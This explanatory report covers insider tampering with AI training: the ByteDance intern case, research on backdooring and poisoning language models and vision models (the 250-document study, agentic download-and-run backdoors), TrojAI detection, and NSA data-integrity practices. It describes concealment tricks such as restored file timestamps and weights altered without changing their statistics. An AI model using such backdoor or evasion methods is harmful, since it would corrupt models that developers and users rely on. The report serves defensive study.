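ByteDance at first left the matter to Tian's university. *字節跳動提告前實習生「竄改代碼」！索賠3638萬元並公開道歉* (廖, 2024) reports that, according to people at the company, ByteDance decided to sue because he kept denying responsibility, blamed another intern and complained to the police about false rumours. Tian now denies blaming anyone else. He says ByteDance had asked him who was writing the posts about the case, and he went to the police to find out.

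A court in Beijing's Haidian district accepted the suit on 25 November 2024, according to *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern* by Xu (2024). The company also asked for 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology. The court later ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) for breach of contract, but rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance appealed. The appeal was still pending in October 2026, and no ruling is known.

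Bloomberg, which saw the first ruling, reported that Tian also lost all his wages, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals three years of intern's wages plus some of the company's legal costs, so the lost wages may be part of that sum. The ruling is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the judges doubted that Tian had sabotaged the project as described or only that the sabotage had cost ByteDance 8 million yuan.

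### Two accounts that do not fit together

Tian gave his own version in a podcast released on 12 October 2026. He said a new intern had been taking other people's computing time and shutting down their programs, and that the team's leader had not dealt with complaints about it. Tian then had the AI model GPT write a program to stop or freeze the new intern's jobs. *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (杨, 2026) quotes him as saying, "This was not poisoning". He accepted that he had been wrong, apologised to the company and called the damages fair.

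Former colleagues replied with a long statement that included code they say came from the company's systems. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) compares the podcast with this statement and ByteDance's notices.

| | ByteDance, 2024 | Tian, 2026 | Former colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | June and July 2024 | About five times in some ten days | March to July 2024 |
| What he did | Wrote and altered code | Stopped or froze jobs by hand | Altered training software and a model's weights, stopped parts of jobs, planted a way to log in |
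| What it affected | One research project | One intern's experiments | Two projects, one of them a large team effort |
| Why | Unhappy with the sharing of resources | Angry at how the other intern treated colleagues | Short of computing power for his own project |

No court has ruled on the colleagues' specific allegations, and Tian had not answered them in public by mid-October. Some of the colleagues who vouch for the statement worked on the affected projects, so they know the events well but also have reason to be angry. They describe months of damage to Goku, a video-generation project that had become a company priority. ByteDance's account differs, and the company had a commercial interest in making the incident sound small. The two accounts may both be right if ByteDance still classed Goku as research.

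Tian's explanation that he wanted to free GPUs for other people has a weak point. Stopping a job frees its GPUs, but a frozen job usually keeps them until somebody ends it. Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026) argues that the methods in the colleagues' statement would have wasted computing power without freeing it for anyone. The statement also dates the first interference to March, when the affected project used fewer than 100 GPUs and was taking hardly any computing power from anyone else.

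### Why the failures looked like ordinary faults

In a large training run, many machines each process part of the data and combine their results at every step. If one machine drops out, the others wait for it. Chips and network links fail often enough at this scale that engineers expect interruptions, and a badly chosen setting can make a model's errors jump, just as tampering can.

According to the former colleagues, Goku's training at first broke down every day or two, and later could hardly run for two or three hours. The failures were intermittent. A machine that had behaved strangely in a large run could pass its tests when engineers examined it alone, Z Finance reports. Teams in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the runs around the clock and met every morning and evening to hand over. When a run worked again after a repair, they could not be sure the repair had fixed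 it.

The earlier project, LlamaGen, generated images from text and used a ready-made language model to process the text. The colleagues allege that Tian altered the copy of that model in a shared folder, in a way that left its overall statistics looking normal. The problem disappeared when LlamaGen's author downloaded a fresh copy, so nobody went on to find out what was wrong with the old one.

The colleagues say Tian also belonged to the investigation's chat group and attended its meetings. He could have learned each day what the engineers suspected and planned to test next. They had opened the discussion to everyone involved because they trusted one another.

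On 30 July 2024 the team found altered code in one machine's copy of PyTorch, the software library that ran the training. The machine's login record listed only its owner and Tian. Tian told the team leader that he had only wanted to study the code, and the team did not pursue the matter further that day. The next morning or afternoon, a colleague found many suspicious files in Tian's personal folder, and the team began matching them to the earlier failures.

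Tian says that ByteDance cut off his access soon after catching him, and that he could not even open the company's chat program. If he kept his access overnight on 30 July, he had time to delete evidence or make further changes. An organisation can suspend someone's access while it investigates and restore it the next day if the explanation proves true.

### Shared machines

ByteDance did not say in its notices whether Tian had permission to use the machine with the altered code. The colleagues say it was not his, so he may have been an authorised user of the cluster but not of that machine. He could evidently log in to it anyway, so whether he had permission mattered less. Tian says the other intern had administrator rights and could also stop colleagues' programs. If that is true, at least two interns could interfere with other people's programs.

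Isolating jobs would limit this kind of sabotage. Each job runs in its own compartment under its owner's identity, and other users cannot log in to it, change its files or stop it. A scheduling program assigns the GPUs and enforces each person's share, so disputes over computing time are settled by a manager rather than by whoever has the most powerful account. Administrators can still access the jobs, so there should be few of them. Isolation also makes it harder for engineers to help each other with a failing run, which is probably why research teams often do without it.

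Code review, in which a second person reads a change before it enters the team's repository, would not have covered the alleged changes to PyTorch, which were made on the machine itself. The colleagues say that scripts used administrator rights to replace the installed files and then restored their old dates and owners, so a check for recently changed files would have missed them. The files' hashes would still have differed from those of the originals. A team can build its software into a fixed package, let only a few people change it, and have every job compare the package's hash with the approved one before it starts.

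### Saved files that carry code

Long training runs regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints, so that they can resume after a failure. Like the models in Microsoft's exposed storage account, checkpoints may be in a format that can run code when loaded. The colleagues allege that Tian used such code to give himself a hidden way to log in.

This allegation matters most for offboarding, because disabling a person's account does not remove code they left in a checkpoint. The code can run again months later under the account of a colleague who loads the checkpoint. If it opens an outside connection, the former employee may be able to regain access without a credential of their own. There is no report that Tian did this after his dismissal.

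Formats such as safetensors store only numbers and a description of how they are arranged, so loading them does not run hidden code. A team that adopts one still has to convert or discard its old checkpoints. The format also does not stop someone from changing the numbers themselves, as the colleagues allege happened at LlamaGen. The team can detect such changes by comparing a shared model's hash with the publisher's, and can help prevent them by giving most users read-only access. The comparison takes minutes, whereas LlamaGen's author reportedly spent weeks searching.

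### Runs that engineers can repeat

A team that records a run's code, data, settings and random numbers can restart it from an old checkpoint to see whether a failure recurs. A failure that recurs on different machines points to the code or data, and one that does not recur points to hardware or something else on a particular machine. One of the alleged changes made machines read the training data in a different order each time, which would have spoiled such a test. But if the team regularly tested whether its runs were repeatable, the failure of those tests would itself have been a clue.

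Large training runs seldom repeat exactly because small differences in the order of calculations add up. Engineers therefore have to decide how much difference is normal. Repeating even a few hours of training on hundreds of GPUs is also expensive. A cheaper method is to run a small standard job every night from the approved software and investigate when its result changes.

If someone changes the training data instead of the code, repeating the training run will not reveal the fault, because both models will learn the same wrong thing. Such a change would also be harder to notice than the sabotage alleged at ByteDance, which caused constant breakdowns and, by the colleagues' account, still took the team more than four months to identify.

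### An old login and 89 terabytes of training data

Another Beijing case did involve an unrevoked credential and AI training data. An engineer surnamed Wang worked on AI-generated short dramas at a technology company. In July and August 2024 his department told staff three times to move their files to another server cluster, after which they would lose the right to use the old one. Wang confirmed that he had read the instruction. On 3 September he logged in to the old cluster with his old username and password, which still worked, according to 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026).

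He found nothing left in his own department's folder. He then tried to list the files of the AI games department, which shared the cluster. When the system was slow to respond, he entered a command to delete them all and went home. Maintenance staff stopped the deletion 17 hours later, after it had removed 89 terabytes, including training material the department had collected over years and models it had developed.

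Wang said he thought the data was no longer needed. Prosecutors concluded that he wanted storage space for an acquaintance's model, which he had agreed to run on the company's machines. In March 2026 a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan in compensation. He appealed and lost.

Wang was still an employee, and he deleted data rather than altering it as a poisoner would. But his login still worked after his right to use the cluster had ended, which can happen whenever an engineer changes teams. His department had announced the change to everyone, yet it seems nobody closed the accounts. Wang's login also had the highest administrator rights on the cluster. With an ordinary account limited to his own department's folder, he would have found that folder empty and been unable to delete anything else.

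## Experiments on how few altered records change a model

Wang's deletion and the breakdowns at ByteDance interrupted people's work, but altered training data may not. Evidence of how it affects a model comes from experiments in which researchers poison their own data and test the result. Most of these experiments use language models, but a few use radio signals or pictures of military vehicles.

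### Why a pattern does more harm than scattered mistakes

Training adjusts the model's weights in small steps, each meant to reduce the error on one batch of examples. Random labelling mistakes push the weights in different directions and largely cancel out, but mistakes that follow a pattern push them the same way each time, so the model learns the pattern.

Suppose an archive contains 10,000 images of trucks, and someone picks 200 at random and relabels them as buses. The other 9,800 pull the weights back towards the right answer, so the model probably gets only slightly worse at recognising trucks. An attacker who wants to lower accuracy noticeably has to change a larger share of the examples. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) therefore measures this kind of damage in language models against ε, the share of the training text that is corrupted. The measure uses perplexity,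 which is higher the worse a model predicts text:

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of a matching clean model) − 1

Both models are tested on clean text, so a value of 0.1 means poisoning raised perplexity on ordinary text by 10%. The damage also depends on the model's size and how long it has trained.

Now suppose that the 200 relabelled trucks all have a marking that appears on no other truck in the archive. None of the 9,800 correct examples then contradicts the false label, so the model can learn that the marking means "bus" and still recognise ordinary trucks. It then has a backdoor, and the marking is the trigger. Any correctly labelled test set can reveal a general loss of accuracy, but testers will find a backdoor only if their test includes the trigger.

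### The 250-document study

The best-known experiment on how many records an attacker needs was a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, each with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). Language models learn by predicting tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The standard training text contained 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently.

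The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and twice the standard amount of text, to see whether more clean text would protect a model of the same size. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds.

The researchers planted a harmless behaviour in which the model was supposed to write gibberish when a certain phrase appeared. They chose it largely because they could measure it straight after the main training. They gave each model 300 clean text excerpts, once unchanged and once with the phrase added, and compared the perplexity of what the model wrote. Gibberish has high perplexity because each token is hard to predict from the ones before it. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

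With 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data, the trigger phrase raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training. The models wrote normally when the phrase was absent. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect them.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The smallest model had 600 million parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens in total. The poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of that text, or one token in about 29,000. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, and the same documents made up 0.00016%, or one token in about 620,000. The last column of the table shows how many documents of this length an attacker would need to fill 0.1%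 of the training text, a share used in earlier research.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

If an attack's success depended on the percentage of altered documents, larger models would be safer because they need more text. An attacker would have to place 155,000 documents in the largest model's training text, which would be hard to do unnoticed. If a constant number is enough, each new batch of clean data gives the attacker more text in which to hide the same 250 documents.

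Spot checks also become less useful when the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the archive grows. Suppose an archive holds 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and reviewers read 10,000 at random. The chance that they read even one poisoned document is about 1%.

A likely explanation, as with the marked trucks, is that clean text does not contain the trigger phrase and so does little to correct what the model learned about it. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution of the altered records.

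Many developers adapt an existing model by fine-tuning it on a smaller dataset, and Souly and colleagues found much the same pattern there. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the model switch more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors, and in one fine-tuning test it reduced their success almost to zero. A developer could therefore remove a backdoor without knowing about it. But this would not protect a team that trains each release on its whole archive, including the altered records.

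Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for much larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code.

### Experiments since then

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous behaviour in models they built to operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made the models issue a command that would download and run an attacker's program. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the general text that the models learned from first, then trained the models further on clean data, as a developer would.

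The backdoor survived, and it worked better in larger models. It succeeded on 13% of test prompts at 600 million parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. A prompt counted as a success if the model issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt was lower. The poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones on general ability tests, so these tests would not have revealed the tampering.

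The training text contained 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% is 100 million, almost 240 times as many as in the 250 documents. When only 0.0005% of the text was poisoned, or about 500,000 tokens, the largest model still issued the command in some tests. More complex behaviour may therefore need more poisoned text to work reliably, though the two studies differ too much for a direct comparison.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports more reassuring results. Poisoned public discussions made models prefer one named thing over another, but further training to follow instructions weakened the effect. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of it, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Ordinary training data may be more likely to counteract a general preference than a reaction to a trigger that never appears in that data.

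Researchers also disagree about whether the success of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran 161 fine-tuning experiments and concluded that it depends on the number. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes another kind of poisoning that depends on the share. In some of the tests in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), adding clean examples of the same kind as the poisoned ones strengthened the planted trait, while adding general instruction data did not. A team that finds 300 altered records therefore cannot conclude from the number or the percentage alone that its model is safe.

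### Expired web addresses

Until a few years ago, most research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues tested that assumption. Several of the largest image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions. Developers download the pictures from the original websites, sometimes when the list is years old. By then, some owners have stopped paying for their domain names, and anyone may buy them. A new owner can put a different picture at the old address, and developers will download it with the old caption.

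The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of the about 400 million images it lists. In their own copy, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified the image they had targeted in 60% of trials.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded such lists, they bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and recorded the requests, without serving any altered pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs of earlier poisoning and found none. The one suspicious domain, in an older dataset, belonged to a reseller showing advertisements.

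Someone who buys an expired domain listed in a dataset acquires what Carlini and colleagues call "residual trust", and an unrevoked credential carries a similar kind of trust. The dataset's users trust an address because of what it contained when someone listed it, and a storage service accepts a key because an administrator once approved its holder. Nobody checks who controls the address or key now. A key stops working when it expires, whereas a domain becomes available for anyone to buy.

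A former data engineer with a working key might be able to change the pictures, the captions and the stored originals, whereas the buyer of a domain can change only the pictures. The sale of a domain also appears in a public register, while the use of an old key appears, at best, in a log that only the organisation can read.

The researchers recommended that datasets include a hash of each picture so that developers can reject any that have changed, and six of the ten datasets adopted the idea. These checks also reject pictures with harmless changes, such as resizing. By August 2022 about 183 million pictures in LAION-400M differed from the originals, and the researchers found nothing malicious in the few thousand domains they examined. Hashes should work better in a closed archive, where nobody has a good reason to change the originals.

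Wikipedia copies its articles at set times, and developers train models on those copies. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a false edit that is live when a copy is made stays in that copy. Similarly, a military team that corrects a label in its archive also has to correct every dataset already copied from it.

### Military vehicles, radio signals and radar

TNO, a Dutch research organisation, ran one of the few public poisoning experiments on models that recognise military vehicles (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, *AutoDetect*, 2025). Large military datasets are rarely public, so the researchers collected 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks from the internet. They added a visible patch to some training images and changed their labels to "military truck". They then fine-tuned two versions of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, and measured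 how often a patch in a new image made the model report a truck.

The table gives the most successful result at each level of poisoning. The F1 score measures performance on clean images. It falls when a model misses or mislabels objects, and a perfect score is 100.

| Model | Training images altered | Attack success | F1 score on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | – | 94.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 28.9% | 80.1 |
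| YOLOv3 | 40% | 52.2% | 71.5 |
| YOLOv10 | None | – | 94.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 10.0% | 87.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 39.4% | 79.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 49.5% | 69.1 |

The attack seldom worked at 20%. At 40% it worked about half the time, but the model was so poor on clean images that an ordinary test would have exposed the problem. In many cases, the models mistook clean images for trucks as frequently as they did patched ones. The wrong labels probably caused most of the errors, and the patch may have contributed little.

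These shares are far larger than 0.00016%, but the dataset was so small that even 40% of it is fewer than 600 images. The researchers therefore altered about as many examples as in the language-model study, and still did not get a clean backdoor. The figure of 250 applies to certain language models and is not a general threshold.

Other image and sensor models were easier to poison. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes a backdoor in a civilian video detector. The backdoor's success rate levelled off once poisoned examples exceeded 0.9% of the data, and the detector's ordinary performance did not drop. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) covers models that identify how a radio signal encodes information, which armed forces can use to work out who is transmitting. In simulations, the attack succeeded about 95% of the time when 5% of the training signals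 were poisoned. Two older methods needed 12% and 15% to do as well.

*Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) uses MSTAR, a public collection of US radar images of tanks and other military vehicles. The researchers slightly changed only the background, in a different way for each type of vehicle, so that a model could learn to identify the background instead of the vehicle. The change was barely visible, but they could detect it by examining which parts of the image the model used. This kind of inspection is easier with the unusual type of model they chose than with most image recognition systems.

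### Searching the images before training

Liezenga and colleagues also built a program that scans a dataset for patches before anyone trains on it. The program learns to redraw ordinary images. It redraws unfamiliar patterns badly, so a large error in one part of an image is a sign of a patch. In a test on images of military vehicles, it rated a random patched image as more suspicious than a random clean one about 94% of the time.

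The program almost always missed the smallest patches, and it cannot detect a changed label. A team would also have to choose a threshold for flagging images. If that threshold wrongly flagged 5% of clean images, then in an archive of 100,000 images with 250 altered ones, reviewers would have to check about 5,000 false alarms.

### TrojAI: searching the finished model

IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced its TrojAI programme in 2019 and started it in 2020. "Trojan" is the programme's term for a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, explains that TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organisations obtain a model from someone else and never see its training data. Searching datasets for poisoned records was outside the programme's scope.

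The programme ran as a series of contests. Test teams from NIST and several research laboratories prepared clean and backdoored models, and kept some of them secret. Teams from companies and universities wrote programs to tell the two kinds apart, and the testers ran those programs on the secret models. Outside researchers could take part through a public leaderboard. The contests covered image recognition, text, agents that learn by trial and error, cybersecurity and, later, large language models. They began with detecting backdoors, and a second phase from 2022 added attempts to remove them.

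Weight analysis, one of the two main detection methods the teams developed, looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, when the team also has clean and backdoored models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out.

In trigger inversion, a program searches for a change to the input that makes the model give the same wrong answer on many examples. If a small change has that effect, it may be the trigger. This needs much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful method in the contests, especially as the models grew. Neither method transferred easily between types of model, so a team that could find backdoors in image models had to do a lot of new work to find them in text models.

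The programme also found backdoors that nobody had planted. A model that has seen cows only on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker who discovers this can exploit it like a deliberate trigger. Detecting such a weakness reveals a real fault but does not show that anyone tampered with the data. A defence team would need its access logs and the history of its dataset to investigate further.

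Removing a backdoor without harming the rest of the model is still an unsolved problem. The methods the teams tried could reduce the threat, but nobody could be sure that a repaired model was clean. A team that owns its training data can instead retrain from a clean copy, if it still has one.

Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a "security crisis". A program cannot search all the text that might contain a trigger, and the trigger can be an idea or the context of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. They recommend having a dedicated team attack models before deployment, sourcing data carefully, recording where models come from, and monitoring them during use. For a small defence project, comparing its archive with a trusted copy may be cheaper than any of the detection methods in the contests, and it can reveal altered records even before a model is trained on them.

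### Would it work on closed military data?

Military archives are better protected than web datasets because an outsider cannot add a document to one by posting it on a website. Anthropic regards the attacker's main difficulty as getting data into the training set, rather than the number of documents needed. People have also already looked at many of the images while labelling them. Liezenga and colleagues argue that thorough testing would reveal a poisoned model that failed on a whole class of vehicles. They also found that no patch size worked consistently, so an attacker would need trial and error, which would be hard to hide.

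A backdoor for a vehicle detector also has to work outside the laboratory, where the trigger will appear at different distances and angles and in changing light, and may be partly hidden. *BadDet+* (2026) cites earlier work in which triggers worked less well as physical objects than when added to images on a computer. It also reports that altering the training data was often not enough to plant a backdoor in an object detector, even when the researchers altered much more of it.

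A former engineer whose credential still works has fewer of these problems. Access is no longer the main difficulty, and the engineer may know how the team tests its models and which images it uses. An engineer who kept a copy of some of the data could also use trial and error on a private computer. Someone who steals the credential gets the access but not the knowledge, unless the files it opens include the team's documentation.

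Anthropic also argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned records before the defender inspects the dataset. Someone with an unrevoked credential can reverse that order by changing the files after the inspection, unless the team has locked the approved version or checks the files again when training starts.

Closed archives are also not fully isolated from outside sources. According to Liezenga and colleagues, developing military detectors without public datasets or ready-made models is very slow and sometimes impossible. A downloaded model can therefore introduce a fault from outside. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often buy fine-tuning data from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, although few researchers have studied how practical this would be. Defence projects also depend on outside firms for labelling.

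A small dataset is easier for a team to check and for an attacker to corrupt. A team with 300 images of a rare missile launcher can check all of them in an afternoon. But someone who changes 60 of them has altered 20% of the model's training images of that launcher, and the team may have too few correctly labelled images left for a reliable test.

Laboratory defences may not work as well in practice either. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids. It finds that researchers often assume they can look inside a model and test it offline, while operators have to keep their systems running, and suppliers do not let them look inside. A military unit that uses a contractor's model could face the same limits.

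No public experiment has used a large, operational military dataset. Liezenga and colleagues call for such an experiment, with real patches photographed in the field, before anyone draws firm conclusions. The existing evidence is stronger for language models than for image detectors. If a former employee could have changed a few hundred of the documents used to train a language model that summarises intelligence reports, the team has good reason to distrust the model, however large the archive. A few hundred altered images are less likely to matter to a detector trained on hundreds of thousands of vehicle images, but the experiments do not establish how many a team could safely ignore.

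## The 2025 NSA guidance on detecting and preventing changes to training data

If a few hundred altered records can matter, a team needs ways to prevent such changes or at least detect them. The main official advice is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) published in May 2025 with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that use AI day to day. In its announcement, NSA (2025) singled out system owners and administrators in the DoD, national security systems and the defence industry. The guidance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires a supplier to follow it.

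The agencies recommend ten practices:

1. Use reliable data sources, and record where data came from and how it changed.
2. Use hashes to check that data stays the same in storage and in transit.
3. Sign the original data, and have whoever changes it sign the new version.
4. Process data on trusted infrastructure.
5. Classify data by sensitivity and control access to it.
6. Encrypt data.
7. Store it on devices that meet federal security standards.
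8. Use techniques that protect privacy, such as masking personal details.
9. Erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them.
10. Keep reassessing the risks.

The first five do most to protect integrity. Encryption does not hinder a former employee whose account still works, because the storage service decrypts the files for any account it accepts.

### An invented example: 250 altered labels

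Suppose an engineer leaves a defence contractor on 1 May. The contractor does not close the engineer's account on the server that holds a training set of one million labelled images, or revoke the key the engineer used to sign approved versions of the set. On 12 May someone uses the account to change 250 labels from "truck" to "bus", then signs the new version with the key. That person could be the engineer, or a thief who found both credentials on an old laptop.

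The team trains a model on the altered set on 20 May. By the time an administrator notices the open account on 30 June, current staff have corrected 30,000 other labels. A spot check would probably miss 250 wrong labels in a million. In experiments on language models, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor.

### Comparing hashes

The team uses a hash function H, such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 32-byte code. It computes the hash of its approved dataset D and stores it:

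h = H(D)

Before training, a program computes the files' current hash, h′, and compares it with h. If the two match, the files can be treated as unchanged, because nobody knows how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

The comparison is useless if the intruder can also replace the stored hash h. An intruder who finds h in the same folder as the data can change the labels, compute a new hash and overwrite h. The team should therefore keep h where accounts with access to the dataset cannot write.

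NSA and its partners recommend that the people who compile a dataset attach a hash to all its raw data. If the contractor hashed only the images, it would miss the change on 12 May, which altered no images. Each record's hash has to cover the image, the label and the record number. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a similar gap in published models. Developers often sign the weights but not the templates and settings that come with them, so an attacker can change those files. Signing and checking the whole release closes the gap. For the same reason, the contractor should also hash its labelling instructions and processing code.

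One hash for the whole set reveals that something has changed, but not which of the million records. A hash tree can find the record. The team hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root. For four records, with ‖ meaning "joined to", the steps are:

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

R = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

To check record 3 against a trusted root R, a program needs only the record, h₄ and h₁₂. It hashes the record, joins the result to h₄ and hashes the pair, then joins h₁₂ to that result and hashes again. If the final hash matches R, the record is unchanged. Each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the one below, so checking one record out of a million takes about 20 steps (2²⁰ is slightly more than a million) and 20 stored hashes, or 640 bytes.

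If the team still has the tree from 1 May, a program can build a new tree and compare the two from the root down, following only the branches that differ. It would find 250 altered records in at most about 6,500 comparisons, but it would first have to read and hash all one million records to build the new tree.

### What a valid signature proves

The engineer's signing key has two parts. The private key, sk, should be known only to the engineer, while anyone may have the public key, pk. To approve a version of the dataset, the engineer computes a signature s from its root:

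s = Sign(sk, R)

The training program rebuilds the root from the files, giving R′, and runs a check:

Verify(pk, R′, s)

The check succeeds only if someone used the signing key sk to sign exactly that root. An intruder with the account but not the key would fail the check, because the altered files no longer match the old signature. In the example, the intruder has the key, signs the new root and passes.

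A valid signature proves which key produced it, but not that the key's holder was still entitled to use it or was the person who did. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes the same limit in a system that protects model weights, where a valid signature does not show whether the key was authorised or had been extracted from the hardware by an attacker.

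The agencies want a team to check the database's certificate each time it opens the database for a training run. If the check fails, the team should abort training and audit the whole database. On 20 May the key is still valid, so the check succeeds and training goes ahead. The guidance does not explain when to withdraw a signing key or what to do with the signatures of someone who has left. It does encourage organisations to use certificate authorities, which issue certificates for keys and can publish lists of the certificates they have withdrawn.

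The agencies also recommend signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge. They cite the standards ML-DSA, which relies on mathematical structures called lattices, and SLH-DSA, which relies on hashes. Anthropic's November 2026 quantum attack on lattice problems falls far short of breaking ML-DSA. Still, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, advises users to choose the highest security level they can and to make the algorithm easy to replace.

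### Revoking the key without losing good work

When someone leaves, the team can set a cut-off time T for that person's key. It then accepts a signature only if two conditions hold:

Verify(pk, R, s) succeeds, and t < T

Here t is the time of signing. Because the holder of a key can backdate a signature, t has to come from a timestamping service. The signer sends the service a hash of the signature, and the service adds the current time and signs both with its own key. The service never receives the dataset. The team rejects any of the engineer's signatures that lacks this timestamp.

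If T is 5 pm on 1 May, the false signature from 12 May fails and everything the engineer approved before leaving remains valid. If the team instead sets T to 30 June, when it found the key, that signature passes. The cut-off should be the moment the engineer's right to sign ended, or earlier if a thief may already have had the key by then.

Revoking a key has no effect until the training program receives the revocation. Setting the correct cut-off on 30 June does not undo the training run of 20 May. A program on an isolated network may also still be using last month's list of revoked keys.

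Sigstore, a widely used system for signing software, avoids long-lasting keys. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains that a publisher logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that soon expires. The publisher signs the file, and Sigstore records the signature in a log that others can inspect. An engineer who leaves therefore has no old signing key for the team to revoke, but the contractor would still have to close the engineer's account, because anyone who can log in to it can obtain a new certificate.

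Flaws in the software can also make the expiry date ineffective. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a bug in Sigstore that let an attacker gain permanent signing access with a single stolen login token.

### Keeping a record that nobody can quietly rewrite

The agencies recommend a signed provenance database with an append-only record of every change. For one of the 250 images, the record might show that a labeller entered "truck" on 3 March and that the engineer's account changed this to "bus" on 12 May. When staff crop, resize or flip an image and keep the result, they should add it as a new entry and describe what they did, so that the team can trace it back to the original.

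Each entry in such a log can contain a code computed from the entry and the code before it:

eₙ = H(eₙ₋₁ ‖ account ‖ time ‖ change)

If someone deletes or rewrites the entry for 12 May, the codes of all later entries stop matching. An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute them, so a separate group should keep a daily copy of the latest code. The agencies say such a database helps ensure that no single party can manipulate the data unnoticed, but that holds only if no single person controls both the log and the copies.

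In the example, the log accurately records all 250 changes under the engineer's name, but nobody looks at it for seven weeks. A simple program that compared the names in the log with the current staff list every night would have raised an alarm on 13 May. It would have missed an intruder who used a shared login or who changed the files directly, bypassing the system that writes the log. Files changed directly would no longer match the hashes in the log, so the team would need both the log and a regular hash comparison.

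Data from outside needs a record that begins before the data reaches the team. For photographs and video, the agencies suggest content credentials, which are signed details that stay attached to a file and describe its origin and edits. They caution that these details do not show whether the content is true. They also advise buyers to consider asking suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material, although a supplier that has not noticed any tampering can honestly certify this.

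Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call for more research into how suppliers could prove the integrity of their data, for instance through a chain of custody that others can audit. Their paper is about the most advanced general-purpose models, but the proposal would also suit defence labelling, which often involves several companies. Suppose a labelling firm passes its work to a subcontractor, which passes it to a government archive. At each handover, the recipient recomputes the root and signs a receipt recording it. If the labels are later found to have been altered, and the archive's receipt shows the correct root, the change happened after the archive received them.

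### A second approver

Banerjee and Aarne also recommend that more than one person authorise any change to a dataset, a measure the NSA-led guidance does not include. The server would accept a new version only with valid signatures from two people on a list of current approvers. The intruder has only one key, so the server would reject the altered version.

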